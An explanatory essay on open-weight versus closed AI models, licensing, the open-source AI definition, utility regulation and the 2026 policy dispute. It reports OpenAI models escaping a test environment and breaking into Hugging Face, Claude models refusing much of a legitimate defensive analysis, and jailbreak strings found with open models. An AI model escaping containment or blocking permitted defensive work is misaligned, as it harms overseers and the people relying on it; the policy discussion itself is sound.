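# Should AI models be published or regulated as a public utility?

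## What an AI model is made of, and what "open" and "public utility" mean

Large AI models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, are very expensive to build, and a small number of companies own the most capable ones. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about who should control them. Some want developers to publish their models so that anyone can run, study and change them. Others want to withhold any model that could help someone make a weapon or break into computer systems. Still others want the state to regulate the owners as it regulates electricity and water companies, or to own the models itself.

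The dispute intensified in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 came close to the best American models, Digital Trends reported in *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. The US government was soon considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese models. People on every side use "open", "open source" and "public utility" loosely, and some of the disagreement disappears once the terms are defined.

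### The parts of a model

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one fragment (a *token*) at a time. Building and running one involves training data, training code, weights and inference code. The policy group Open Future noted in *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* that analysts mostly agree on this list.

*Training data* is the text, images and other material from which the model learns. The data can't be run like a model, but anyone who has it can search it for a copyrighted novel, private medical details, or questions from an exam on which the developer later advertised a high score. Researchers can also experiment with it. *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), published by the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes an experiment with Olmo,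 a language model from the institute Ai2. Researchers inserted new information into the training data and observed when the model memorised it and when it forgot it. They could do this because Ai2 publishes the full dataset and copies of the model saved during training.

*Training code* prepares the data and carries out the learning. The program feeds the model a passage, compares the model's guess at the next token with the real one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. A person with the training code can see how the developer filtered the data and reuse the method. To train a working model, she still needs the data and a great many chips. The French company Mistral trained its Large 3 model on 3,000 Nvidia H200 processors, according to Nvidia's page on the model.

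A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, fine-tune it on their own examples, train it to stop refusing requests, and measure what happens inside it as it runs. But no one can read through a trillion numbers and see which documents produced them.

*Inference code* loads the weights and does the arithmetic each time someone uses the model. By itself it does almost nothing, and this is why "publish the code" is a weaker demand than it sounds. Take the smallest possible model, which multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results:

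y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

That line is all the code. If the weights are 1 and 0, the model returns the first input. If they are ½ and ½, it returns the average, and if they are 1 and −1, the difference. If a company published the line but kept the weights private, the public could not tell which of these models it was running. The inference code of a language model is a much longer version of that line, and one program can run many models that behave quite differently. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* on AI contrasts models with the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system: people wrote the kernel line by line and other people can read it, whereas a model acquires its abilities in training, often in ways its makers cannot predict or explain.

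A commercial chatbot also has layers beyond these parts, including filters on questions and answers, and standing instructions that the company places before each user's message. A developer can publish the weights and keep these layers private. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, argues in *A New Framework for Open Source AI* (2026) that nobody can judge a model's safety from the weights alone, because the risk also depends on the surrounding system.

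### Levels of release

Developers choose how many of the parts to hand over, and on what terms.

| Level | What outsiders receive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Answers from a model on the developer's servers, through an app or a programming interface (API) | Claude Fable 5, Anthropic |
| Open weights, company licence | Weights and the means to run them, with conditions on some users | Kimi K3, Moonshot AI |
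| Open weights, permissive licence | Weights and the means to run them, with almost no conditions | Mistral Large 3, Mistral |
| Full publication | Weights, training code and training data | Olmo, Ai2 |

The levels overlap. Some closed developers let customers change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it through the API, without giving them the model's files. Moonshot published a 47-page technical report with K3 but not the complete training data. Mistral released Large 3 under a more permissive licence than K3's but disclosed less about it. The European Open Source AI Index, which catalogues what developers disclose, found Large 3's weights available for download but found no training code, no paper and no information about the data.

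Most models that their makers call "open" fall in the two middle rows. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative asks for. Some models outside that sample are fully published. Olmo is one, and Mozilla points to a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Open weights are now common. A catalogue cited in Clubic's *Open source ou open weights* listed 648 language models in November 2026, of which 310 had open weights, 241 did not, and the rest were unclassified.

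### Licences

A person who has downloaded a model still needs permission to use it, which developers give in a licence. Permissive licences come from ordinary software. Under the MIT licence, users may do nearly anything with the work, including sell it, if they keep the copyright notice. The Apache 2.0 licence also grants patent rights and requires users to mark the files they change. Mistral chose Apache for Large 3, and the Chinese company DeepSeek chose MIT for V3.2, according to a comparison by the software vendor Verdent.

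Company licences start from similar wording and add conditions, usually aimed at competitors. *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*, in The Indian Express, describes one example. Most users get terms close to the MIT licence. But a business that sells access to language models must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before making any commercial use of K3 if its yearly revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million. Very large companies that build products on K3 also have to meet a branding requirement. Meta publishes its Llama models under its own company licence.

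Other licences forbid particular uses, whoever the user is. The international project that built BLOOM, an early open language model, included a list of prohibited uses in its licence. Mistral released *Mistral Large 2.0* (2024) under a research licence that excluded commercial use. Such bans are hard to enforce once the file is on someone else's computer. *Beyond the Binary* (2025), by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, cites reports that Chinese military researchers had used Meta's models although the licence prohibited military use. They conclude that access to the weights matters more for governance than the legal terms do.

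Software licences rely on copyright, and courts have not settled whether anyone can hold copyright in a model's weights, which are numbers computed by a machine. The Open Source Initiative takes no position on this, so it uses the word "terms" for weights and "licences" for code.

### The 2024 definition of open-source AI

The Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024, after consulting more than 100 people from 27 countries. To qualify, a developer must release a system on terms that let anyone use it for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it, without asking permission. The developer must also supply what a person would need in order to exercise those freedoms:

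- the parameters, meaning the weights and other settings;
- the complete source code for processing the data and for training and running the system;
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Data information means a description of all the training data, including any that the developer cannot share. It covers where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list all public datasets and all data sold by others, and say where to get them.

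Before the definition was released, volunteers tested it on existing models. Olmo passed, as did Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. BLOOM would probably have passed with a different licence. Mistral had released Mixtral, an earlier model, under Apache 2.0, but it failed because the company had not supplied the other parts. The Initiative regards these results as a trial of the definition and does not certify models.

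The dispute is over training data. Within days of the definition's release, Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy objected in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (2024) that the public cannot reproduce a system if it cannot obtain the training data. He blamed the drafting process, writing that the Initiative had refused to publish a definition that no existing system could meet, and so had fitted the standard to products already on the market, which benefited the companies that made them. Kühn did not claim to know the right rule. He considered publicly available, freely licensed training data the ideal, but allowed that some compromise might be acceptable and expected the question to take a decade to settle. Meanwhile, he wanted the text downgraded to "recommendations". A year later Amanda Brock, who heads the British group OpenUK, and Bruce Perens,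 who wrote the original definition of open-source software, told FOSS Force (2025) that they also still opposed the definition.

The Initiative's practical defence, set out in its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), is that the law often lets a developer train on material that it may not pass on. Patients may consent to the use of their records to train a medical model but not to the publication of those records. European copyright law permits text and data mining of protected works but not their redistribution. Requiring developers to release all their training data would confine open-source AI to models that can be trained on open data, which the Initiative thinks is a tiny niche. Its conceptual defence is that data is not equivalent to source code, because people who want to change a finished model usually fine-tune its weights rather than retrain it from the raw text.

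That last claim holds for most modification but much less for study. A description of the data only partly answers whether a model saw a particular document, or why it favours one group over another. Kühn's objection here is well founded. His complaint about timing is also stronger now, because the Initiative itself cites Olmo as trained entirely on open datasets, so at least one model would have met a stricter definition. The medical example still stands, because no wording of the definition can make patient records publishable. The Initiative's texts also differ on the data that developers *can* share. Its FAQ requires developers to share such data, while the definition requires only a listing and, as Clubic points out, has no clause compelling anyone to publish a dataset.

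Mozilla and the Initiative have a more basic disagreement about whether "open" has a threshold. Mozilla's framework grades each part of a system separately. The Initiative treats open source as a pass-or-fail test, and a licence like K3's fails because of its revenue limit. A pass-or-fail test is more useful to legislators, who need to know which systems an exemption covers. In October 2026 the Initiative held the first of its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), a series of meetings on the future of the definition. Version 1.0 is still in force.

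### Why "anyone can download" is not "anyone can run"

Suppose a developer publishes a model with one trillion parameters and stores each as a single byte. The file is one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and takes about 22 hours to download over a home connection of 100 megabits a second. Storing each parameter in two bytes, a common format for greater precision, doubles the file size, and using half a byte halves it.

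Running the model is harder, because the chips need fast access to all the weights. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a typical server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes. Some of that is needed as working memory for each conversation, and engineers leave a margin. The hardware calculator ApX appears to count about 90 per cent of a chip's memory as usable, which leaves 1,015 gigabytes on the server, and for Mistral Large 3 it adds some 33 gigabytes on top of the weights. By that estimate, the one-terabyte model narrowly fails to fit on eight chips, so its owner must compress it further or buy a bigger system.

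An owner could instead read the weights from disk. At five gigabytes a second, reading the file once takes 200 seconds, and a model that uses every weight needs the whole file read for each token. A 400-token answer would take about 22 hours.

Developers reduce the computation with a design called *mixture of experts*, in which the model uses a small share of its weights for any one token. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion at a time, but the rest must still be held in memory. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026), put the published files at 1.56 terabytes and calculated that holding them would take 25 Mac minis, each with the maximum 64 gigabytes of memory. Moonshot recommends a cluster of 64 or more accelerators. Raymond (2026), in *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要？*, estimated that 12 to 16 H200 accelerators would give usable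 speed, at a cost of 100 to 200 million yen, or very roughly a million dollars. Moonshot's figure is probably higher because serving many customers cheaply takes more hardware than getting the model to work.

None of this applies to small models. Mistral AI publishes models with as few as 3 billion parameters, which can run on a single ordinary machine. But most people will use the largest open models through a company that hosts them. They still benefit, because several hosts can offer the same model and compete on price. A firm or university with its own servers can also run the model itself and keep its data on its own premises. K3 is too big for most users to run themselves, and its licence requires the larger businesses that could host it for them to get Moonshot's agreement.

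### Public utilities

The term "public utility" comes from the regulation of railways, gas, water and electricity. It covers companies, usually private, that supply something people cannot easily do without and often face little competition. In return for their position, they usually have four duties that an ordinary shop does not.

The first is to serve everyone. An electricity company must connect any customer in its area who asks and pays, including those on unprofitable streets. It must also not discriminate between customers in the same situation. The US Federal Power Act bars companies that sell wholesale power across state lines from giving any customer an "undue preference or advantage". A factory may still pay less per unit than a household if it costs less to supply. The same Act requires "just and reasonable" prices, which regulators have traditionally set to cover a company's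 costs plus a fair return on its investment. Finally, the company needs a licence to operate. In the United States, for example, a company needs a federal certificate to build an interstate gas pipeline and federal approval to abandon the service.

Legislators and regulators can impose some of these duties without the others. When the US Federal Communications Commission brought broadband under utility-style law in 2015, it banned providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic but chose not to set their prices. A proposal to make AI companies "utilities" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which duties would apply. All four together would require a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI to sell access to any paying customer, including rivals, on equal terms and at supervised prices, and to hold a government licence. That licence would be the state's permission to do business, unlike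 K3's software licence, which gives the public the developer's permission to use its work.

### Three different demands

"AI should be open" and "AI should be a public utility" between them cover at least three demands.

Some people want governments to *allow* publication, leaving the decision to the developer. The companies that signed a July 2026 industry letter against sweeping limits on open-weight models were asking for this, so OpenAI could sign it while keeping the weights of its leading models private.

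*Requiring* publication is a far stronger demand, because the state would compel an owner to give up something it would rather keep. Anyone who makes this demand has to specify which parts of the model the owner must publish. Otherwise, a company ordered to publish "its code" could comply by releasing only the inference code, which reveals about as much as the one-line formula above.

*Regulating the owner as a utility* leaves the weights with the owner and controls the terms on which it sells access to the model. Someone who thinks publishing weights is too dangerous can consistently support this, while someone who wants publication allowed may oppose it as needless interference. Compulsory publication would remove much of the reason for controlling prices, because any cloud company could host the model and charge less than its maker, unless very few companies owned the machines needed to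 run it.

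## The case for publishing models

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that twenty-five companies and organisations published on 24 July, is the fullest recent statement of the case for openness. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, promoted it in his first post on X. The signatories wanted to head off a crackdown. Two days earlier the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another, in this case Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Moonshot had already denied such accusations. The same day nearly 200 startups wrote to President Trump to oppose a ban on Chinese open-weight models, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. They argued that a ban would raise small companies' costs and entrench a few American suppliers.

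### What the signatories asked for and what they conceded

The signatories want the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They want targeted laws and contracts against unlawful copying through distillation, but no sweeping limits on the technique itself.

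They also concede the main point against them, that a developer gives up control of a model's weights by publishing them, and that altered copies are hard to track down or undo. They still oppose a ban because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of similar ability. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

The weakest step in the letter is its claim that restrictions are "premature". The word implies that a restriction could one day be justified, but the signatories don't say what would justify it. If the test is a demonstrated harm, many people will have downloaded the model responsible by the time anyone applies the test, and a new rule will affect only its successors. Waiting for evidence is reasonable for models that could do only modest damage, but much harder to defend for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Dario Amodei,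 Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a company post that developers should have to test all sufficiently capable models before release.

### The arguments and their premises

The most familiar argument is about cost. Few organisations can afford to train a large model. Once a developer publishes the weights, a hospital or a small firm can start from a finished model "without training one from scratch or paying frontier-model prices for every task", as the signatories put it. (*Frontier* models are the most capable of their time.) The hospital might use an open model to sort incoming letters and pay for a closed one only when a problem is hard. This works if open models are good enough for most of the work. In late July, ComplexDiscovery reported that the testing company Artificial Analysis had given the open model K3 57 points on its index, about three behind the strongest closed model.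 Closed developers have released stronger models since then, but an organisation doesn't need the best model to sort letters, so the argument can hold even if the gap is fairly large.

Competition between hosts should push prices down further, towards the cost of the computing. The signatories expect competition to spread to chips, applications and services. *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, adds *harnesses*, the software that fits a model to a particular job. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, adapts Claude to programming. The commentary argues that a closed developer will build only a few harnesses, whereas anyone can build one for an open model. This overstates the contrast, since outside firms also build products on closed models through an API, although the developer can change its terms or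 cut them off.

This argument works only if the licence lets hosts compete and somebody keeps paying to train models that other people will sell. K3's licence requires larger hosts to reach an agreement with Moonshot first.

Customers also have reason to want the weights because they can then keep the models they adapt. If an insurer spends a year adapting a closed model to its claims, the adapted model stays on the developer's servers. The insurer has little to take elsewhere if the developer retires the model or raises the price. With an open model, the insurer owns a copy of the adapted version and can keep its customers' records on its own machines. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, made a similar point about research in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), saying that losing access to Chinese models would be a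 "big problem".

The Brookings commentator also argues that a model running on the device itself keeps working when the network fails and avoids delays of tens of milliseconds, which matter to a search-and-rescue drone. A closed developer could offer the same benefits by selling copies under contract, but publication lets customers with the necessary hardware run the model without the developer's consent. An organisation that can't afford the roughly million-dollar server K3 requires can switch between hosting companies, so it isn't tied to one supplier, but its data is still on someone else's computers.

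The signatories' argument about scrutiny comes from open-source software. Closed models, they write, "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", whereas many researchers can examine an open model, find its flaws and develop safeguards. Outsiders can run more kinds of test on a model they hold. But the comparison with software fails in two places. Nobody can spot a fault by reading a model's weights the way a programmer can by reading code. And when volunteers fix a flaw in Linux, the maintainers send out an update that most users install. A developer can't make anyone replace a model they have already downloaded, and an attacker has good reason to keep the flawed version. The argument therefore supports publication much better as a way to find problems than as a way to correct them.

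Advocates can point to a recent incident as evidence that open models help defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish open models. Hugging Face's engineers first asked Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable to help analyse the attack, but the models refused much of the work because their safeguards blocked studying an exploit as well as using one. The engineers instead ran their own copy of a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

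The episode shows that a closed supplier's safeguards can block a legitimate defender when it most needs help. It doesn't show that publication helps defenders more than attackers, as the signatories' argument requires. Amodei thinks it at least as likely that attackers would gain more, especially in biology. A closed developer could also fix this failure by vetting security teams and relaxing its filters for them. Advocates of openness would reply that defenders should not have to depend on a company's approval.

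The last argument is that publishing models keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. The signatories warn that relying on a few closed models "leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers", any one of which could become a single point of failure. The Brookings commentator fears that such companies would also shape regulation to keep newcomers out. Publishing weights takes away a developer's power to decide who may use a model, but it may not spread power more widely. If power comes from owning chips and data centres, publication moves it from the companies that train models to the companies that run them, several of which signed the letter.

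### Who signed, and what they stand to gain

The original 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Mistral and Hugging Face, along with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and two non-profits, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend. Amazon and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, appear on the later list that Microsoft hosts. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, but Anthropic had not. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) called it the only frontier lab to decline.

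OpenAI's signature is the hardest to interpret. On 22 July, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI's spokesperson said then that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework to evaluate new models and manage their risks. The next day its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", according to Fortune (2026). A company can hold all of these views and still sign, because it can describe the testing regime it wants as timely rather than premature. The loose wording helped the letter attract signatures, but it also makes their number a poor measure of how much the signatories agree.

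Most of the original group had a commercial reason to sign. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it benefits from every additional model that creates demand for them (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). In March, Nvidia announced plans to spend $26 billion over five years on developing open-weight models, according to *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The same article interprets Microsoft's signature as a hedge, since Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI but also rents servers to customers who run open models. Meta's free models make it harder for rivals to charge for theirs. Venture capital firms fund startups that could never afford to train a large model themselves.

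Anthropic has the opposite interest. Like OpenAI, it earns its money by selling access to models that nobody else holds, and both companies are preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei denied that Anthropic was protecting its business and wrote that it had never advocated a ban. None of these motives makes an argument false. But the commercial motive for open models matters to the competition argument, because companies that publish models to make money elsewhere can stop publishing them when that is no longer profitable.

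In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained the company's motives in an essay titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He expected open AI to become the standard, as the open operating system Linux had after it became cheaper and more adaptable than the closed versions of Unix that companies sold. He argued that developers wanted to adapt models to their own needs, protect their data and avoid dependence on one seller, and he estimated that running Llama 3.1 cost about half as much as running a comparable closed model.

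Zuckerberg then explained how Meta would benefit. Apple's control of the iPhone had constrained Meta's apps for years, and he did not want another company to control the technology Meta would build on next. Selling access to models was not Meta's business, so it would lose less than OpenAI by giving them away. Meta would also gain if outside developers improved Llama and built tools for it.

On safety, Zuckerberg argued that large institutions with open models and plenty of computing power could hold smaller malicious users in check. He doubted that secrecy would stop China, because its spies could steal a file small enough to fit on a portable drive. The 2026 letter repeats most of this, but the dispute over China has changed. He was defending American publication against the fear that China would benefit, while by 2026 American companies were defending their right to use models that China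 had published. Meta has moved its leading models to closed access.

### Should the law require publication?

Some people go further than the signatories and say that developers should have to publish their work, at least when the public has paid for it. Supporters of "public money, public code", a campaign that the Free Software Foundation Europe began in 2017, want a law requiring publicly funded software developed for the public sector to be released under a free licence. They reason that taxpayers have already paid for the work, so other agencies and citizens should be able to reuse it without buying it again.

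The principle is easy to apply to a model built with public resources, like the Swiss one, whose makers already publish it in full, but harder to apply to Claude or ChatGPT, which private investors mostly funded. An advocate would have to argue that tax breaks or publicly funded research count as public funding, and explain why those subsidies entitle the public to a copy of the model when drug companies and carmakers receive similar help without giving up their designs.

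Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and put $38 million into it in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In his first complaint, *Musk v. Altman* (2024), he told a California state court that the founders had agreed to run OpenAI as a non-profit and make its technology open-source, "balancing only countervailing safety considerations". He asked the court to order OpenAI to keep making its research and technology "available to the public". Because he alleged a broken promise rather than a general duty to publish, a victory would have bound only OpenAI.

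OpenAI's written promise was weaker than Musk's demand. Its articles of incorporation, which Musk quoted, committed it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", and both "seek" and "when applicable" leave OpenAI considerable discretion. Musk also did not explicitly ask for the model's weights. He complained that OpenAI had withheld GPT-4's architecture, hardware and training method and charged the public for each token, so a court could have decided that a detailed technical paper would satisfy "available to the public".

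Musk also raised a version of the public-money argument. He claimed that a donor to a non-profit gets back about 50 cents of each dollar through lower taxes, so the public helps finance any company that starts as a charity and later becomes for-profit. At that rate, taxpayers would have covered about $19 million of his own $38 million, compared with the $10 billion that the complaint says Microsoft invested. Musk used this to argue that OpenAI had an unfair advantage over ordinary startups. He did not claim that taxpayers had bought a right to the models.

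No judge ruled on any of this. *Elon Musk Chooses to Abandon Suit Against OpenAI, Sam Altman* (Bloomberg Law, 2024) reported that Musk withdrew the suit on 11 June 2024, the day before a hearing. He kept the right to sue again and then went to federal court, where only two of his 26 claims remained by the trial, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust. He had also changed the remedies he wanted. *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026) lists up to $134 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm, a return to non-profit status and the removal of Altman and Brockman, but mentions no request that OpenAI publish its models.

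On 18 May 2026, an advisory jury found after two hours that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the claims. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, as Goldman (2026) stressed in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*.

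Most advocates of openness don't want to force developers to publish their models, because the benefits they cite (lower prices, customer control and help for defenders) require only that some good models be open. Huang wrote that the world needs both open and closed models. The Brookings commentator wants both kinds of developer to thrive, partly because control over their products gives closed developers a strong reason to invest.

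Publishing a model can make it harder to recover the cost of training it. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $2 in computing for every million tokens it produces. If the developer expects to sell a quadrillion tokens, it must charge $3 per million to cover both costs. A hosting company that downloads the weights has no training cost to recover, so it can charge $2.10 and make a profit. Some developers publish anyway because they make money elsewhere, as Nvidia does, or because they use a licence like K3's to make large hosts negotiate. A law that required publication on permissive terms would take away the second option and leave a company like Anthropic with no obvious way to pay for its next model, unless the state paid.

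Compulsory publication would also prevent developers from withholding models they consider dangerous. Even Musk's complaint made an exception for safety, and any statute would need one too. Officials or judges would then have to decide which models were safe to publish. In the United States, the government would probably also have to compensate developers. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be such property.

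Many of the signatories have closed products to protect, and they prefer a law that only permits publication. Under such a law, the public would get only the models that companies choose to release, for as long as they choose, which the letter doesn't address. Meta has already shown how quickly a company can change its mind.

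## The case for restricting the release of dangerous models

Most people who want to restrict the release of AI models want developers to withhold only a small number of very capable ones. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, see what people do with them, or update the safeguards on other people's machines. Supporters of restriction therefore conclude that a developer should not publish a model that could help someone cause a disaster if defenders could not prepare in time.

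A developer loses this control over any model it publishes, even one that sorts a hospital's letters. Nobody has reason to withhold that model, because nobody could do much harm with it. The argument for restriction therefore depends on the conditions about disaster and defence, which only very capable models could meet.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

A developer that holds a model back can still publish it later, but it cannot withdraw a model it has published, so it has a reason to wait when it is unsure how dangerous the model is. Suppose that publishing would bring benefits worth 10 units every six months, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the model would enable harm worth 400. The expected harm is 20. Waiting six months gives up benefits worth 10, so the developer should wait if six months of tests would reveal the danger. If the chance of harm is only 1 per cent,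 the expected harm is 4 and the developer should publish at once. Waiting also makes no sense if the tests would reveal nothing.

A developer that sells access through an API can limit how fast customers use the model, close their accounts, and inspect the examples they upload for fine-tuning. It loses these controls when people run the model on their own computers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) suggests partial substitutes, such as checking hosting sites for dangerous altered versions. But control over a closed model helps only if the developer uses it well. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face after OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for a test. OpenAI took around ten days to identify the problem, according to *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026).

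Anyone who runs an open model can remove the filters its developer put around it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) notes that a user could remove the safety filter from Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by deleting one line of code. Users can also train a model to stop refusing harmful requests, and researchers are still trying to build safeguards that withstand such training.

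Published weights can also make closed models less safe. In 2023 researchers used two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to find strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests. The method also worked against GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard. Unlike the other dangers, this one doesn't require the open model to be very capable.

### When attack is easier than defence

Seger and colleagues accept that publishing ordinary software has helped defenders more than attackers, but they expect the balance to shift towards attackers as AI models improve. Attackers can remove a model's safeguards and add dangerous abilities, while researchers need a great deal of time and computing power to find a model's flaws and often have no simple fix for them.

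Amodei's main example is biology. In his post for Anthropic on 27 July 2026, he worried that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. He argued that defenders would need years to respond, even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid vaccines.

The case is less clear in computer security. Attackers need only one weakness, while defenders have to cover them all, as Mishcon de Reya points out. But defenders can use the same model to find the weakness first, and they can often send out a fix in days. The firm considers the argument for restriction much stronger once models consistently beat human experts at attacking computer systems.

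The danger of releasing a model also depends on who can use it. Tse and colleagues think the largest open models would mostly be misused by well-funded groups, because running and altering them takes expensive hardware and expertise. With a smaller model, one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered version for everyone else. A criminal who wanted to use an altered K3 would still need a million-dollar server or a company willing to host it.

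Restricting a model's release mostly delays access to dangerous capabilities. It does little to stop a government that can train its own model or steal one, and others catch up as training becomes cheaper. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020 and that an equally powerful model would have cost $450,000 by September 2022. A delay helps if defenders use it, for example by getting companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences. It helps more in biology, where defences take years to build, than in computer security.

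### Where the argument came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), asked whether openness would be good for the world in the long run. He wrote before large language models existed, and he worried more about competition between laboratories than about criminals with a downloaded file. He considered several kinds of openness separately:

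- Openness about *safety techniques* seemed to him clearly good, provided it did not reveal too much else.
- Openness about *goals*, meaning what a laboratory plans to do and who governs it, was generally welcome. Rivals who expect to share in the benefits have less reason to cut corners.
- Openness about *capabilities*, meaning what its systems can do and what it expects next, would help society to prepare but might intensify the race.
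- Openness about *science and source code* would spread benefits quickly in the near term but could be dangerous as laboratories approached superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

If every laboratory has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so the race becomes closer. In Bostrom's example, a laboratory has a working system but needs six more months to make it controllable. It can do that work if its nearest rival is two years behind, but if the rival is two months behind, it has to skip the work or risk losing the lead to a rival that skips it. The same problem arises if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

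Bostrom also considered a technology that makes destruction easy and protection difficult, such as an engineered microbe. The more independent groups have it, the more likely it is that one of them will release it, by accident or on purpose. If *n* groups each have an independent probability *p* of releasing it, the chance that none does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 per cent, that chance is about 90 per cent for ten groups, 37 per cent for a hundred, and almost zero for a thousand. Publishing the weights of a model that could design such a microbe would make *n* very large.

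He also saw real advantages in openness. It makes a small group less likely to monopolise AI, and it lets outsiders help with safety, which is useful because a laboratory can fool itself more easily about whether its system is safe than about whether it works. He called his conclusions tentative. He considered the option of a laboratory starting open and closing later, as OpenAI and Meta have since done, but a laboratory that can reverse its policy can't use it to assure anyone that it will share advanced AI.

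Seger and colleagues applied the argument to model weights shortly after Meta published Llama 2. The group included more than twenty researchers, many of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They defined a *highly capable* model as one that performs a broad range of mental tasks, often as well as a person or better. They were concerned about *extreme risks*, meaning significant physical harm and disruption to key functions of society. They avoided the word "frontier" because a model that can help build a weapon remains dangerous after better models overtake it.

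They judged that the models of 2023 were arguably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks, but thought it prudent to assume that the next generation might be. They didn't say what test result would mark that threshold, so nobody can say exactly when a model crosses it. They recommended that developers assess how outsiders might alter a model before they publish it, and that governments enforce safety measures, through licences and fines if necessary.

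The paper also responds directly to the claim that publication spreads power. Publishing weights helps most with building things with AI and least with giving the public a say in how companies govern it. People can also benefit from a dangerous system without having a copy. For example, a trusted laboratory could run a model that designs both medicines and poisons, and distribute only the medicines. Advocates of openness can fairly ask who would choose the laboratory, but a company that publishes a dangerous model also decides for everyone else.

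### Three current proposals

| Proposal | Who decides | Which models | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2026 | A mandatory testing system, with no tester named | All "sufficiently capable" models, open or closed, with no figure given | Tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release |
| Centre for Future Generations, July 2025 | Developers, using standards that government AI safety institutes help to write | Models above safety thresholds still to be defined | Credible evidence that developers can mitigate the risks |
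| Concordia AI and Z.ai, November 2026 | The developer, voluntarily | Open models close to the frontier | Tests of altered versions, and comparison with tools people already have |

Amodei rejects a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models, because the people he fears are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He calls open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He worries most that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI for its own army and police, a danger he thinks is the same whether or not the government publishes the weights. He therefore wants to limit China's access to chips and stop large-scale distillation. He proposes testing to address misuse and *alignment* problems, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

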